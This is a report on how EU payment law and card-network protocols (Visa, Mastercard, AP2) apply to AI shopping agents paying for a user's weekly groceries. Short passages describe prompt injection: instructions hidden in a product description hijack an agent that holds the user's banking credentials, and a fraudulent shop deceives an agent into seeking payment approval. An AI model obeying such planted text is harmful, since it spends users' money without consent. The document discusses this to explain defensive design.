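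**Low-value payments (Article 16).** A remote payment of up to 30 euros can go through without SCA if the payer's earlier remote payments since her last SCA either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. Read literally, the conditions count only *earlier* payments, so four payments of 30 euros would pass under the first and six under the second. Most of Ana's baskets exceed 30 euros. An agent could split an 80-euro basket into three payments and, under the second condition, get two baskets through before the third set off a prompt, but a thief testing a stolen card might produce the same pattern. Ana's own small purchases use up the same allowance, and any SCA she passes elsewhere with the card resets it, so she could not predict which order would require her to authenticate.

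**Transaction risk analysis (Article 18).** A PSP with a good fraud record may skip SCA for payments that its systems score as low-risk. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the thresholds. The larger the payment, the lower the PSP's fraud rate has to be:

| Payment up to | Highest permitted fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest permitted fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
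|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is based on the PSP's payments as a whole, not on Ana's own history. The PSP adds up the value of all unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments of a given type over 90 days, including those that passed SCA, and divides it by the value of all its remote payments of that type. The EBA has explained that a PSP needs a card fraud rate of 0.13% or less to exempt card payments of up to 100 euros. On 100 million euros of remote card payments, that allows 130,000 euros of fraud. To exempt payments of up to 500 euros, the PSP could have only 10,000 euros of fraud on the same volume. A PSP that exceeds the threshold for a band two quarters in a row loses the exemption for that band until its rate has been at or below the threshold for a quarter.

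Ana's 80-euro orders fall in the lowest band, and so does the mistaken one for 95. The harder condition is that the PSP's real-time analysis of each payment must find no abnormal spending or behaviour, no unusual information about the payer's device or software, no malware, no known fraud scenario, no abnormal location for the payer and no high-risk location for the payee. An agent that orders at three in the morning from a data centre in another country could fail several of these checks at once. After some weeks of regular orders to the same two shops, the pattern might come to look normal, since the analysis must take past spending into account. The PSP would still assess each payment separately, though, and if one order scores badly, it has to require SCA, which Ana can't complete while she is asleep.

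A PSP's fraud rate counts unauthorised payments as well as fraudulent ones, so if a bank accepts that Ana never consented to a 95-euro order, that order adds to its rate. A bank with many customers whose agents overspend could come closer to losing the exemption for all its customers.

### Who starts the payment?

A merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) is a card payment that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement with the payer. Phone bills and streaming subscriptions often work this way. Article 97 requires SCA when the payer initiates a payment, so the rule does not cover payments that only the payee initiates. The amount thresholds and fraud rates do not apply to them either. Ana would pass SCA once with each shop in January, and the shops would charge her card after each order until April.

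Some in the industry want agents to pay this way. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, by the consultancy Reply, starts from variable recurring payments (VRPs), a British open-banking arrangement. The user passes SCA once to set up a mandate with caps and named payees, and later payments within the mandate need no fresh check. As the card equivalent, the paper proposes MITs with explicit consent scoped to the agent.

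Whether that is lawful depends largely on two answers on the EBA's website, which Commission staff wrote. Under the first, *Applicability of SCA to 'card payments initiated by the payee only'*, a card payment normally counts as initiated by the payer through the payee, because using a card implies an act by the payer. It can count as initiated by the payee alone if the payer has given the payee a mandate to start the payments, the mandate rests on an agreement between them for goods or services, and no payment needs a specific prior action by the payer to trigger it. Setting up the mandate remotely requires SCA.

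The second answer, the EBA's *Payee-initiated transactions with irregular period or variable amount*, applies the same test to payments whose dates and amounts vary. A trade association for payment institutions had asked about several cases, including automatic top-ups when a prepaid balance falls below an agreed level. Neither answer is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what PSD2 means.

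Ana meets most of the conditions. She has named two shops and can make an agreement with each, and it doesn't matter that her baskets vary. The dispute is about what triggers the payment, because the shop charges her card only after her agent has placed an order.

On one reading, the arrangement is acceptable. Ana does nothing when the order is placed; she last acted in January. The questioner who asked the EBA to leave MITs out of SCA argued that the payer may be asleep when the charge comes and cannot authenticate it, which fits Ana's case. An agent that reorders coffee when the cupboard is empty also resembles the prepaid balance that tops up automatically, since an event agreed in advance triggers both payments.

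On the other reading, agent payments are not merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). The same questioner contrasted MITs with purchases in which a customer has stored her card with a shop and clicks the purchase button each time. There the payer triggers each payment, and strong customer authentication applies. Ana's agent clicks the same button, so if the software is her tool, she triggers the payment. Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, conclude that agent payments are not equivalent to MITs, because in an MIT the payee initiates the transaction within the card scheme's processing. The top-up example also supports this reading, because there the merchant watches the balance and starts the payment when it runs low, whereas in Ana's case the decision is made on the payer's side and the shop responds to it.

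The second reading fits the two answers better. The first would also put the shop in the awkward position of arguing both that whatever Ana's agent does counts as her act, to hold her to a 60-euro order, and that she did nothing, to avoid SCA. These positions are just about compatible, because contract law is concerned with whose act an order is, whereas the answers may be concerned only with whether a human being was involved at the time. But SCA exists to keep impostors out, and an impostor can easily step in when software places an order over the internet. The question remains open. The EBA's *Article 97*, an index of its answers on SCA, lists none whose title mentions AI agents.

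PSD2 has no separate category for agent-initiated transactions, though Payment Expert describes them as a new category beside consumer-initiated and merchant-initiated ones. The directive defines a payment transaction as one initiated "by the payer or on his behalf or by the payee", and an agent's payment fits "on his behalf". Since Article 97 mentions only the payer, somebody could argue that payments made on the payer's behalf do not require SCA. That would be strange, because an unlicensed program would then face a lighter check than a supervised payment initiation service, which also sends orders for the payer and is subject to dynamic linking under Article 97(4).

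A shop that wants to use MITs could trigger the payments itself. Suppose Ana agrees that every Thursday at noon the supermarket will pack whatever is on her list, or a default basket if the list is empty, and charge her up to 80 euros. The agent may edit the list all week, but the shop starts the payment on a fixed schedule. This is much closer to a subscription with a varying bill. Somebody could still object that the agent's edits determine the amount, but the test in the answers is what triggers a payment, not what sets its size.

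The arrangement works only with shops that Ana has signed up with. An agent searching the web for the cheapest flight to Buenos Aires has no standing agreement with the airline it picks. A mandate given only to the agent provider doesn't solve this, because the provider is not the payee.

### Paying from a bank account

PSD2 defines a direct debit as a payment that the payee initiates with the payer's consent, so nobody has to rebut a presumption that the payer initiated it. According to PayTechLaw's *EBA clarification*, the EBA has concluded that the debit itself needs no SCA, and that setting up the mandate remotely needs SCA only if a PSP takes part, because Article 97 places duties only on PSPs.

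If Ana sets up a direct debit by entering her account number on the supermarket's own website and ticking a box, there may be no strong authentication at any point. This route has the fewest legal obstacles for an absent payer, but it also gives the least assurance that Ana was the person who ticked the box. Her right to a refund within eight weeks, without giving a reason, partly compensates for this. PSD2 also does not require anyone to check who is typing when Ana enters her grocery instruction in the agent provider's chat window and no PSP is involved.

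The rules are stricter for credit transfers. If the agent pays through a payment initiation service, the bank must apply SCA with dynamic linking to each transfer unless an exemption covers it. An earlier login does not satisfy this requirement. Ganado Advocates' *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions* explains that opening the account and starting a payment are separate triggers, and a bank may ask for SCA twice in one session. Under a recital to the standards, a service that only reads account information may rely on a standing mandate, but the recital describes consent to payment initiation as given for each payment. The recital does not override Article 64, which allows consent to a series of payments, but it shows what the drafters had in mind.

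The agent provider may itself need a licence. Grabowski and Costea find that software which starts payments from an account using only a payment protocol, with no licensed firm in between, may be providing a payment initiation service. If so, both licensing and SCA requirements would apply. They compare this arrangement to screen scraping, in which a program logs in to a bank's website as the customer. A licensed service must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. It can pass on an order that the payer has settled, but if it also chose the amounts, it would have to show that it had not altered what she asked for.

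Some banks already let merchants debit an account up to a limit that the customer sets in online banking, which is close to what Ana wants. The EBA's *Payee-initiated transactions with irregular period or variable amounts for account payments* concerns whether banks that offer this must also open it to outside firms. The Commission answered that PSD2 does not prevent payees from using payment initiation services in this way but gives them no right to do so. It added that payment initiation had developed in ways that lawmakers did not anticipate in 2015. An agent provider that wants to build on this arrangement has to find banks willing to offer it.

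### Why the agent should not hold Ana's codes

Because of these restrictions, Ana might be tempted to give the assistant her banking password and let it read the one-time codes sent to her phone, so that it could pay while she slept. The bank would receive two correct authentication elements and a code linked to the right amount and payee.

PSD2 forbids this through obligations on both the user and the issuer. Article 69 requires the user to take all reasonable steps to keep her security credentials safe and to use her card according to its terms. Article 70 requires the issuer to make sure that nobody else can access those credentials. If Ana breaches her obligations deliberately or through gross negligence, she can lose her protection against unauthorised payments.

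The shortcut also undoes the security that SCA is meant to provide. The two elements are supposed to be independent, but a program that has the password and can read the messages holds both in one place. Anyone who takes control of that program, perhaps with instructions hidden in a product description that it reads, can use it to start a transfer and confirm it. The bank's records would also show that Ana confirmed a payment of 95 euros to the supermarket at 3:12 a.m., when it could be established only that a program with her password did.

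Fingerprints are harder to hand over than passwords, because Ana cannot type a fingerprint into a chat. But a program that controls her unlocked phone might still be able to tap through a prompt that asks only for a confirmation. The rule on separate secure environments therefore matters more once she lets an assistant operate the device.

A licensed payment initiation service may lawfully pass a payer's credentials to the bank through safe channels, and the bank must let it rely on the bank's own authentication procedures. The service must identify itself to the bank for every payment and may not store sensitive payment data, so it cannot keep Ana's codes for later. An ordinary agent provider does not have this status and cannot use this route.

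### Wallets that authenticate for the issuer

Many people already authenticate through a company other than their bank. When Ana pays with her phone's wallet, the phone checks her fingerprint and the issuer relies on the result. PSD2 places the duty to authenticate on the payment service provider, in this case the issuer, so the issuer remains responsible for whether the check meets the standards even when another firm carries it out.

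The rules on enrolment are fairly clear. Under Article 24 of the standards, the issuer must ensure that only the user is associated with her credentials, devices and authentication software. If she makes that link remotely, for example by adding her card to a digital wallet at home, the step requires SCA and is the PSP's responsibility. The EBA has published six answers on SCA in digital wallets that build on Article 24 and on Article 97 of PSD2.

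Agent payments add a firm that stores the payment credentials and releases them to the agent. Grabowski and Costea call this firm a credentials provider. They think it can often be treated like a pass-through wallet, which hands over card credentials without holding any money, and like a technical service provider, which PSD2 exempts from licensing. The bank's use of such a firm may count as outsourcing, which is subject to supervision, and may also fall under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. How much of this applies depends on how the system is designed.

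None of this removes the need for Ana to be present. A wallet might store her January approval and release a payment token for each order, but if she counts as the one initiating the order, the issuer still needs two authentication elements and a new code for that amount and payee. A key in her phone can serve as the possession element, but she has to provide the fingerprint or PIN herself. Nor can the assistant be registered as a second user of her credentials, because the enrolment rule allows only Ana to be linked to them. The live purchases that Visa announced in July stayed within these limits, with a cardholder's passkey used for every payment.

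### What SCA has done to fraud

The latest joint figures on payment fraud from the EBA and the European Central Bank run to the end of 2024. Fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) was stable at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, although losses rose from 3.5 billion euros in 2023 to 4.2 billion in 2024 (EBA, 2025). They judged that SCA remained effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards.

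The overall fraud rate is a poor guide to the risk in buying groceries. Losses of 4.2 billion euros at a rate of 0.002% imply total payments of roughly 210 trillion euros, most of which must be large transfers between companies. Comparisons within card payments are more useful. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where strong customer authentication (SCA) often does not apply. This is consistent with SCA reducing fraud, but part of the gap may have other causes, since criminals can choose where to use stolen card details and will prefer shops whose other checks are also weak.

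Comparisons of payments with and without SCA inside Europe are also hard to interpret. Silent Eight, a software vendor, points out that the same report found higher fraud rates for some payments that had passed SCA. SCA may still be useful, because PSPs exempt payments they have already scored as safe, which leaves the riskier ones in the authenticated group. The law firm A&O Shearman reads the large number of fraudulent card payments as a hint that criminals exploit the exemptions, but people also use cards for many small purchases, which would raise the count anyway.

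The two authorities describe payer manipulation as the growing type of fraud. For example, a caller pretending to be from the bank persuades somebody to send money, and the victim completes SCA herself with her own phone and fingerprint. Dynamic linking helps only if she notices that the payee is wrong. Shopping agents were too rare in 2024 to affect these figures, but they give fraudsters another target. A fraudster can build a shop that deceives the agent, which then prompts Ana to approve a plausible amount to an unfamiliar name. If she confirms it, the fraudster gets the money even though SCA has worked as designed.

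## Registering the agent with a card network

Strong customer authentication establishes that Ana is the payer, but it doesn't show her issuer or the supermarket which program placed the order, or which company is responsible for that program. Mastercard, Visa, American Express and the Chinese network UnionPay now offer programmes to supply this information. Each network keeps a list of agents it has admitted and gives them payment tokens that the other firms in the payment chain can recognise.

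These tokens work like the ones in a phone wallet, except that only one particular agent may use each token. If Ana connected the same card to two assistants, each would have its own token, and her issuer could tell their purchases apart.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay in April 2025, requiring agents to be registered and verified before they can make payments. According to Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce*, each agent goes through a security review, and once Mastercard has certified it, the agent joins a list of trusted agents that merchants can check.

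Ana then has to connect her card and prove that she approves of the agent using it. Basis Theory, a payments software vendor, says in its documentation *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* that Mastercard, not the agent provider, runs this check on a page that Mastercard hosts. Mastercard then issues an agentic token, which this agent uses in place of her card.

The token also has to work at shops that have not prepared for agents. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explains that the agent enters a version of the token that fits the standard fields of the shop's card form, so the shop can leave its checkout as it is. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce* says that the network, the agents and the issuers are making most of the changes for now, and that a merchant's main task is to stop blocking legitimate agents.

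Ana's issuer can see that a payment came from a certified agent and apply its own rules to it. It might set a lower payment limit for agents than for Ana herself. Mastercard also wants agents to record what the customer asked for, her budget and her preferred shops, and to share this with issuers and merchants. It describes the exchange with merchants as "future facing". Until that exchange is available, the supermarket can recognise a trusted agent and a valid token but can't see Ana's 80-euro ceiling, so she would probably still owe the supermarket for a 95-euro order.

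Ana's assistant may log in to her supermarket account, but Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* says it may not pay with the card she has saved there. Such a payment would have no agentic token, so to the issuer it would look like one of Ana's own. The issuer couldn't adjust its checks for an agent or detect that the rule had been broken. The shop might notice, but only if it can recognise the agent when it logs in, so the system depends heavily on cooperation.

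### Visa Intelligent Commerce

Visa's programme for agent payments, Visa Intelligent Commerce, also combines registration with agent-specific tokens. Visa's current documentation sets out three stages for an agent provider: a sandbox for development, a certification environment and live operation. The provider needs Visa's approval to enter each stage, and connecting to the sandbox takes about ten business days. The provider must also join Visa's token and passkey services, meet security and compliance requirements, and register its agent with the Visa Agent Registry Service. Visa uses the registry entry to check the agent's signature whenever the agent asks for payment details.

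For each purchase or series of purchases, the agent sends Visa a payment instruction. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires each instruction to include a description, an expiry date, an amount above which the payment should fail, and evidence that the customer was verified. The agent may add a preferred merchant and a weekly schedule. Most of Ana's mandate fits this format: groceries, 80 euros, every week until mid-April, with an entry for each shop. None of the listed fields can hold her monthly limit of 300 euros, so her assistant would have to track her monthly spending itself.

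When the agent asks for payment details for a particular purchase, Visa checks the request against the instruction. When the shop's payment request arrives, Visa checks it against what the agent asked for. An agent that requested 63 euros for a supermarket should therefore not be able to spend 630 euros at an electronics shop.

### The signed web request

The shop has a different problem from Visa and the issuer. The agent reaches the shop's website before any payment takes place, and the site's security software may mistake it for a hostile bot. Shops used to sort automated visitors by the name a program gives itself and by its internet address. Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce* that a program can fake both. They write for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and worked with Visa on a remedy, the Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa released the protocol in October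 2025 (Visa, 2025).

Under the protocol, the agent signs its requests to the shop's site with its private key. The signed request contains the address of the site and page, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the agent's public key and a random value that the agent uses only once. It also contains a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop, or Cloudflare acting for it, then carries out these checks:

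1. It looks for the signature and reads the key identifier.
2. It fetches the matching public key from a directory that the card network runs, unless it already has a copy.
3. It checks that the signature has not expired. In the sample request that Lohe and Allen print, the signature is valid for an hour.
4. It checks that nobody has used the random value before.
5. It reads the tag.
6. It reassembles the signed text and tests the signature with the public key.

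An eavesdropper who copies the request gains little, because the random value works only once and the signature is valid for only one page of one site. Mastercard builds on the same emerging standard, Web Bot Auth, but keeps its own directory of agents.

The agent can also attach a token that identifies Ana as the customer, so the shop can link the visit to her account and credit her loyalty points. The agent signs this token with the same key as the request and includes the same random value, so nobody can move the token to another request.

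Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the introduction to the protocol's sample code, tells merchants that the signature proves both the agent's legitimacy and the user's consent to its actions. The signature does not prove consent, because the signing key belongs to the agent and Ana signs nothing when her assistant visits the shop. The shop learns that an agent on Visa's list claims to be acting for her, and it has to trust the list. The signature in the sample request covers only the site and the page, so it would remain valid whatever the agent put in the basket.

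### American Express and UnionPay

American Express is both the network and the issuer for its own cards, so the company that registers an agent also approves its payments and already knows the cardholder. In April 2026 it released a developer kit. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the kit's five services: registering agents, linking cards to them, recording what the cardholder wants, issuing payment credentials and reading the contents of the basket. At launch, the technical specifications for registration and baskets were still under development. The kit went to "select developers", according to The Paypers' *American Express launches ACE Developer Kit and Agent Purchase Protection*.

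American Express lets an agent pay only after the cardholder has explicitly approved a purchase intent. The cardholder can see her linked agents, and the purchases they have yet to make, in its app. The company has promised to cover some errors by registered agents, but it reserves the right to suspend or limit agent purchases at any time. It can also refuse a payment for its own reasons, whereas Visa or Mastercard would usually need the issuer, a separate company, to do that.

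UnionPay puts more emphasis on openness. It launched its Agentic Payment Open Protocol in April 2026 with a test in Hong Kong, in which an assistant from the technology company Evonet booked a taxi through the ride platform Hoppa (UnionPay, 2026). Antara News' *UnionPay Launches Agentic Payment Open Protocol Framework* quotes the company as saying that "any compatible agent" can join on a plug-and-play basis. In practice, this may be only slightly looser than Mastercard's and Visa's lists of approved agents. Caixin Global's *When AI Spends, Card Networks Scramble to Keep Payments Safe* (2026) reports that the protocol checks the agent's identity and the user's intent, and that UnionPay began with 19 partners, including banks and AI developers.

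### Ana's first order

Suppose Ana has a Visa card and her assistant's provider has completed registration. She signs up on 15 January and stays by her phone to confirm the first order. Visa's documents imply the following sequence, in which at least one party can stop the process at each step.

1. Ana enters her card, and the assistant sends Visa an enrolment request. *Visa* can turn the card down, because the service accepts only cards that it can replace with a token of the right type.
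2. The issuer decides whether to link Ana's phone to the new token. It can agree at once or ask for more proof, such as a code sent by text message or a confirmation in her banking app. If Ana can't provide this, the *issuer* has in effect refused. If she can, her phone creates a passkey.
3. Ana states her terms and confirms them with the passkey. The assistant sends them to Visa as a payment instruction. *Ana* can decline to confirm, and *Visa* can reject an instruction that lacks a required element.
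4. The assistant visits the first supermarket's site with a signed request. The *shop* can turn it away even if the signature is valid, since the protocol obliges nobody to sell to agents.
5. The assistant fills a basket for 63.40 euros and shows it to Ana. *Ana* can reject it.
6. The assistant asks Visa for payment details, giving the instruction's reference number, the total, and the shop's name, web address and country. *Visa* can refuse if the agent's signature doesn't match the registry or if the request doesn't fit the instruction. A total of 95 euros should fail here. Otherwise the assistant receives the token details with a one-time code.
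7. The assistant enters these at the checkout, and the shop passes them to its processor. Either the *shop* or the *processor* can decline the order.
8. Visa compares the shop's payment request with the assistant's earlier request and replaces the token with the real card number. *Visa* can stop a payment that doesn't match. The *issuer* then checks Ana's balance, the signs of fraud and whether the payment meets the rules on strong customer authentication, and gives or refuses issuer approval.

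Afterwards the assistant reports the result to Visa. In later weeks, the process starts again at step 4, but Ana is asleep when it reaches step 5. The developer guide lets an agent collect payment details only after the customer has chosen one of the options it found, and nobody makes that choice in the second week. The instruction format allows for standing orders, since it can include a weekly schedule and an expiry date months away. But the guide's sequence, like the EU's authentication rule, depends on the customer being there to choose.

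### What the token does and doesn't show

By step 8, the issuer has good evidence that the payment comes from the agent that received this token, draws on Ana's card, and meets the conditions that Visa checked. Nobody can imitate the agent just by copying the token from the supermarket's records, because each payment also needs a new one-time code, and Visa gives codes only to the agent whose signature matches the registry.

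The issuer has much weaker evidence that Ana wanted this basket. When an agent asks for payment details, Visa requires the amount and the merchant but makes the list of products optional. Thirty kilos of flour for 45 euros would therefore pass every check after step 5. The agent also writes the description in the instruction, so even a perfect match between instruction and payment may only show that the agent was consistent. American Express plans to use basket details when it approves payments and settles disputes, so it would see the flour. Somebody would still have to judge whether thirty kilos is a reasonable reading of "groceries". Verifiable Intent, the signed format from Mastercard and Google, is meant to provide some of the missing evidence of what Ana wanted.

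Even the check on the merchant can go wrong. The agent gives Visa the shop's name and web address, while the shop's processor uses the details it has on file, which may show a parent company or an abbreviation. Visa's overview of the service says that somebody has to link the two before they can be compared reliably. Linking them too loosely could let a payment to the wrong shop through, while linking them too strictly could make Ana's ordinary orders fail.

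When Visa registers an AI agent, it is in effect vouching for the company that operates it. To enter the company in its token service, Visa requires the company's legal name, website, city, country and contact address, along with a tax number or details of its relationship with a card processor. None of these fields describes the model that will choose what to buy. Certification tests whether the company's software works properly with Visa's systems. A shell company can also supply a legal name and tax number, so the value of registration depends heavily on how thoroughly Visa carries out its other checks. A valid signature from a registered agent also does not show whether someone has manipulated the agent into buying the wrong thing.

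### Who decides which agents get in

Each network sets and applies its own admission rules. Large agent providers can probably register without much trouble. Smaller ones can work through what Visa calls an agent enabler, a company registered with Visa that connects other providers under its own identifier and handles onboarding and certification. This may save a small developer months of integration work, but it leaves the developer dependent on both Visa and the enabler. Someone who runs a home-made shopping agent on her own computer has no company name or tax number to submit, so she would need a registered firm between her and the network. She could give her agent an ordinary card number instead, but her issuer might then mistake its odd behaviour for fraud.

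Cloudflare has announced a single setting that lets a shop admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, bypassing the site's other bot defences. This helps small shops with no security staff, and they can still block agents altogether. But a shop that uses the setting relies on the networks' judgement about which agents are safe. If many shops do so, honest but unregistered agents will be treated as bots.

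The networks also have a commercial interest in which agents they admit. Mastercard sells merchants tools for building their own shopping agents, including one based on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Adds Tools to Ease Agentic Commerce for Merchants* (2026). It therefore decides whether to admit agents that may compete with its customers' agents, but it has a reason to admit them because it earns money from the payments they make.

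The networks reply that open access would be worse. Forestell (2025), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, argues in *From bot to buyer* that merchants have spent decades tuning their defences to stop anything that doesn't behave like a human, so they will block legitimate agents too unless those agents have a trusted way to identify themselves. Visa recorded a 25% rise in malicious transactions started by bots over six months, and a 40% rise in the United States. He also argues that a common standard is the only practical solution, because more than 175 million merchant locations can't each build a separate connection for every AI platform.

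Uncertainty about which technical standard to adopt was the most common obstacle in The Payments Association's survey of British online retailers, named by 39% of them. Among small retailers the share was 44%, although the survey included few of them.

The fraud figures show why shops want to tell bots apart, but they are less persuasive as an argument for admission rules because they don't measure whether registration reduces fraud. A criminal with stolen card details can skip registration and pose as a human customer at the ordinary checkout, as he does now. Registration protects most clearly against theft of the agents' own tokens and impersonation of known agents. It also lets the network exclude a company whose agents misbehave. Forestell doesn't compare fraud on agentic tokens with fraud on other tokens at the same shops, which would be a useful test.

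Mastercard, Visa and Ant International, the company behind the Alipay+ payment service, have begun work on shared rules for identifying agents. Digital Transactions reports that the rules would link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, set common certification requirements and provide for continuous monitoring of transactions. Monitoring could catch an agent that starts to behave differently after a change of model, which a check at registration can't. Common certification would also spare small developers from applying to each network separately, but a developer who failed it could lose access to both card networks and a major wallet service at once.

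## Writing a mandate that others can check

Registration with a card network gives the supermarket and Ana's issuer little evidence of what she asked her assistant to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to supply that evidence through signed documents. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the person is away. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

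Under AP2, Ana signs her limits in January. For each purchase, the agent signs the basket and sends it with her signed limits, and the shop and the payment firms compare the two. They don't have to rely on the agent's account of what she wanted, which matters because AP2's designers assume that an attacker may have manipulated the agent.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides the work among five roles:

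- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the basket with its prices and delivers the goods.
- The credential provider looks after the payer's cards or other means of payment and releases a payment token for each purchase. A phone wallet or a card network could do this.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment and checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
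- The trusted surface is the screen on which the payer reads and approves the mandate. It could be in a banking app, a wallet or an ordinary, non-AI part of the shopping app.

A company can play several roles and has the duties of each one it plays. AP2 assumes that the shopping agent uses a language model, but the trusted surface must not use one. The merchant, the credential provider and the processor may use AI to communicate, but they must run their checks in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, not rely on a model's judgment.

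A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent gives it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and it goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. This split keeps the shopping list away from the payment firms and the payment details away from the merchant.

Each mandate has an open and a closed form. An open mandate states conditions for a future purchase, such as a list of shops or a maximum price. A closed mandate records one finished purchase. A person who is present for the purchase approves the closed mandates herself, although according to AP2's documentation an ordinary checkout would often work just as well in that case. A person who will not be present approves open mandates, and the agent later adds closed mandates that must meet those conditions.

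### Buying sneakers while the buyer is away

The documentation includes a worked example in which an agent buys a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers for 199 dollars, under a cap of 200. The purchase goes through these steps:

1. The buyer tells the agent what she wants. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of these sneakers from one named merchant, and an open payment mandate for up to 200 dollars to the same merchant.
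2. The trusted surface shows her both drafts. This is her chance to catch a misunderstanding, because the agent wrote them. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs both open mandates with a key that the agent cannot use. Each mandate contains the agent's own public key and an expiry time 3,600 seconds later. The buyer can now leave.
4. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout that lists the sneakers, the price of 199 dollars and a 30-day returns policy.
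5. The agent draws up a closed payment mandate and a closed checkout mandate for this purchase and signs them with its private key. In the example, it does so 13 and 19 seconds after the open mandates were created.
6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and releases a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token to the merchant, along with the open and closed checkout mandates. The merchant checks these and passes the token to its processor.
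8. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
9. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt.

The credential provider and the merchant each first verify the signatures, from the agent's back to the one on the open mandate. They then confirm that the closed mandate has not changed anything the open one fixed, and check every condition in the open mandate. The credential provider confirms that the 199-dollar payment is under the 200-dollar limit and that the payee is on the list. At 201 dollars it should refuse, and the merchant would have no token to charge. The merchant checks the product, the quantity and its own name.

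The program that runs the checks must treat any condition it does not recognise as failed. The merchant or the credential provider can then ask for the buyer to come back and approve the purchase herself. A merchant can also do this when a vague request leaves it unsure what she wants.

Each receipt identifies the closed mandate it refers to, and the agent stores both receipts with the mandates. After a successful purchase, the agent may not use the same open mandates for a second pair. AP2's documentation suggests putting ordinary code in front of the agent's signing key so that the language model can't sign arbitrary content.

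### What the hashes and signatures tie together

A signature shows who approved a document, but the parties also need to know that the documents belong together. AP2 uses hashes for this. A hash is a short code that a formula computes from a longer text. Changing one character of the text produces a different code, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same one. Three hashes link the documents in the sneaker purchase:

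| Hash begins | Computed from | Appears in | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NivWhuq | The merchant's signed checkout | Both closed mandates | Using the payment for a different basket |
| FzLoxbb | The open checkout mandate | The open payment mandate and the closed checkout mandate | Combining the buyer's payment limit with someone else's shopping instruction |
| uixoHem | The open payment mandate | The closed payment mandate | Attaching the payment to a different mandate with a higher cap |

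If the merchant raises the price to 209 dollars after the agent has signed, the checkout's hash changes and no longer matches the one in the closed mandates. A thief who copies both open mandates can't use them, because they name the agent's public key and the thief doesn't have the matching private key. If the agent changes the cap from 200 dollars to 2,000, the signature on the open payment mandate is no longer valid.

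Hashes also keep some details private. In the open checkout mandate, hashes replace the names of the sneakers and the merchant, and the agent reveals the text behind a hash only to a party that needs it. If the buyer had approved five shops, each would learn only that it was on the list. The trusted surface can add dummy hashes so that nobody can count the real entries. Each hidden entry includes a random value, because otherwise someone could hash every product in a catalogue until one matched. The payment firms receive a hash of the merchant's checkout and could guess its contents in the same way, so the merchant has to use a signature method that gives identical baskets different hashes.

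If the buyer later disputes the purchase, someone can collect the four mandates and two receipts and recompute every hash. AP2 describes the result as evidence of what the user and each role saw, but it has no rules for deciding the dispute.

### Who vouches for the buyer

In the sneaker example, the buyer signed nothing. The key used to sign the open mandates is labeled "agent-provider-key-1", so the company that supplies the agent signed them for her. It first showed her the mandates on its own trusted surface and obtained her consent. AP2 calls this the trusted agent provider model. The company must make sure that the agent can't reach the signing key or use it without the trusted surface.

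The alternative is the user credential model, in which an issuer that shops trust, such as a bank, gives the user's wallet a digital credential in advance. When the user approves a mandate, the wallet signs it with a key tied to that credential. In the documentation's example, the purchase of a 150-dollar pet rabbit, the wallet reveals only the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identifier for the credential. The agent there writes both the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates to be signed, so the wallet should check that they match. Otherwise the user could read one thing and approve another.

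The user credential model suits small agent providers, because a shop that trusts the credential's issuer doesn't need a separate relationship with each provider. The provider model is easier to start using because it needs no credential in advance, but every shop and payment firm has to decide which providers to trust. Most would probably rely on lists like those of the card networks, which bring problems over who gets admitted.

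The choice of signer also affects what Ana can prove. Suppose her mandate permits 800 euros an order and she insists that she approved 80. If her wallet signed it, the record contains a signature from her own key over the figure 800. This may not help her, but the provider could not have produced that signature without her wallet. If the provider signed, the record contains only the provider's claim that she saw 800 and agreed, and the provider may be the party she is accusing. AP2's answer to a question about accountability describes a card network comparing the details of a dispute with the "user-signed" checkout mandate, which doesn't exist if the provider signs.

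### Ana's mandate in AP2

AP2 can express four of the terms in Ana's standing instruction without much trouble:

| Ana's instruction | AP2 condition | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Two named shops | Allowed merchants in the checkout mandate, allowed payees in the payment mandate | Yes |
| At most 80 euros an order | Amount range, maximum 8,000 cents | Yes |
| Every week | Agent recurrence, weekly, at most 13 times | Yes, for the payment mandate |
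| 15 January to 15 April | Range of payment dates, plus an expiry time | Yes |
| 300 euros a month | Budget | Only as one total with no monthly reset |
| Groceries | Line items | Only as named products for one checkout |

The amount range applies to the final payment, so the delivery fee counts towards the 80 euros; Ana's sentence left this open. The documentation defines the amount range in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and its example budget is 1000.00 with no unit. A program that confuses cents with euros could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

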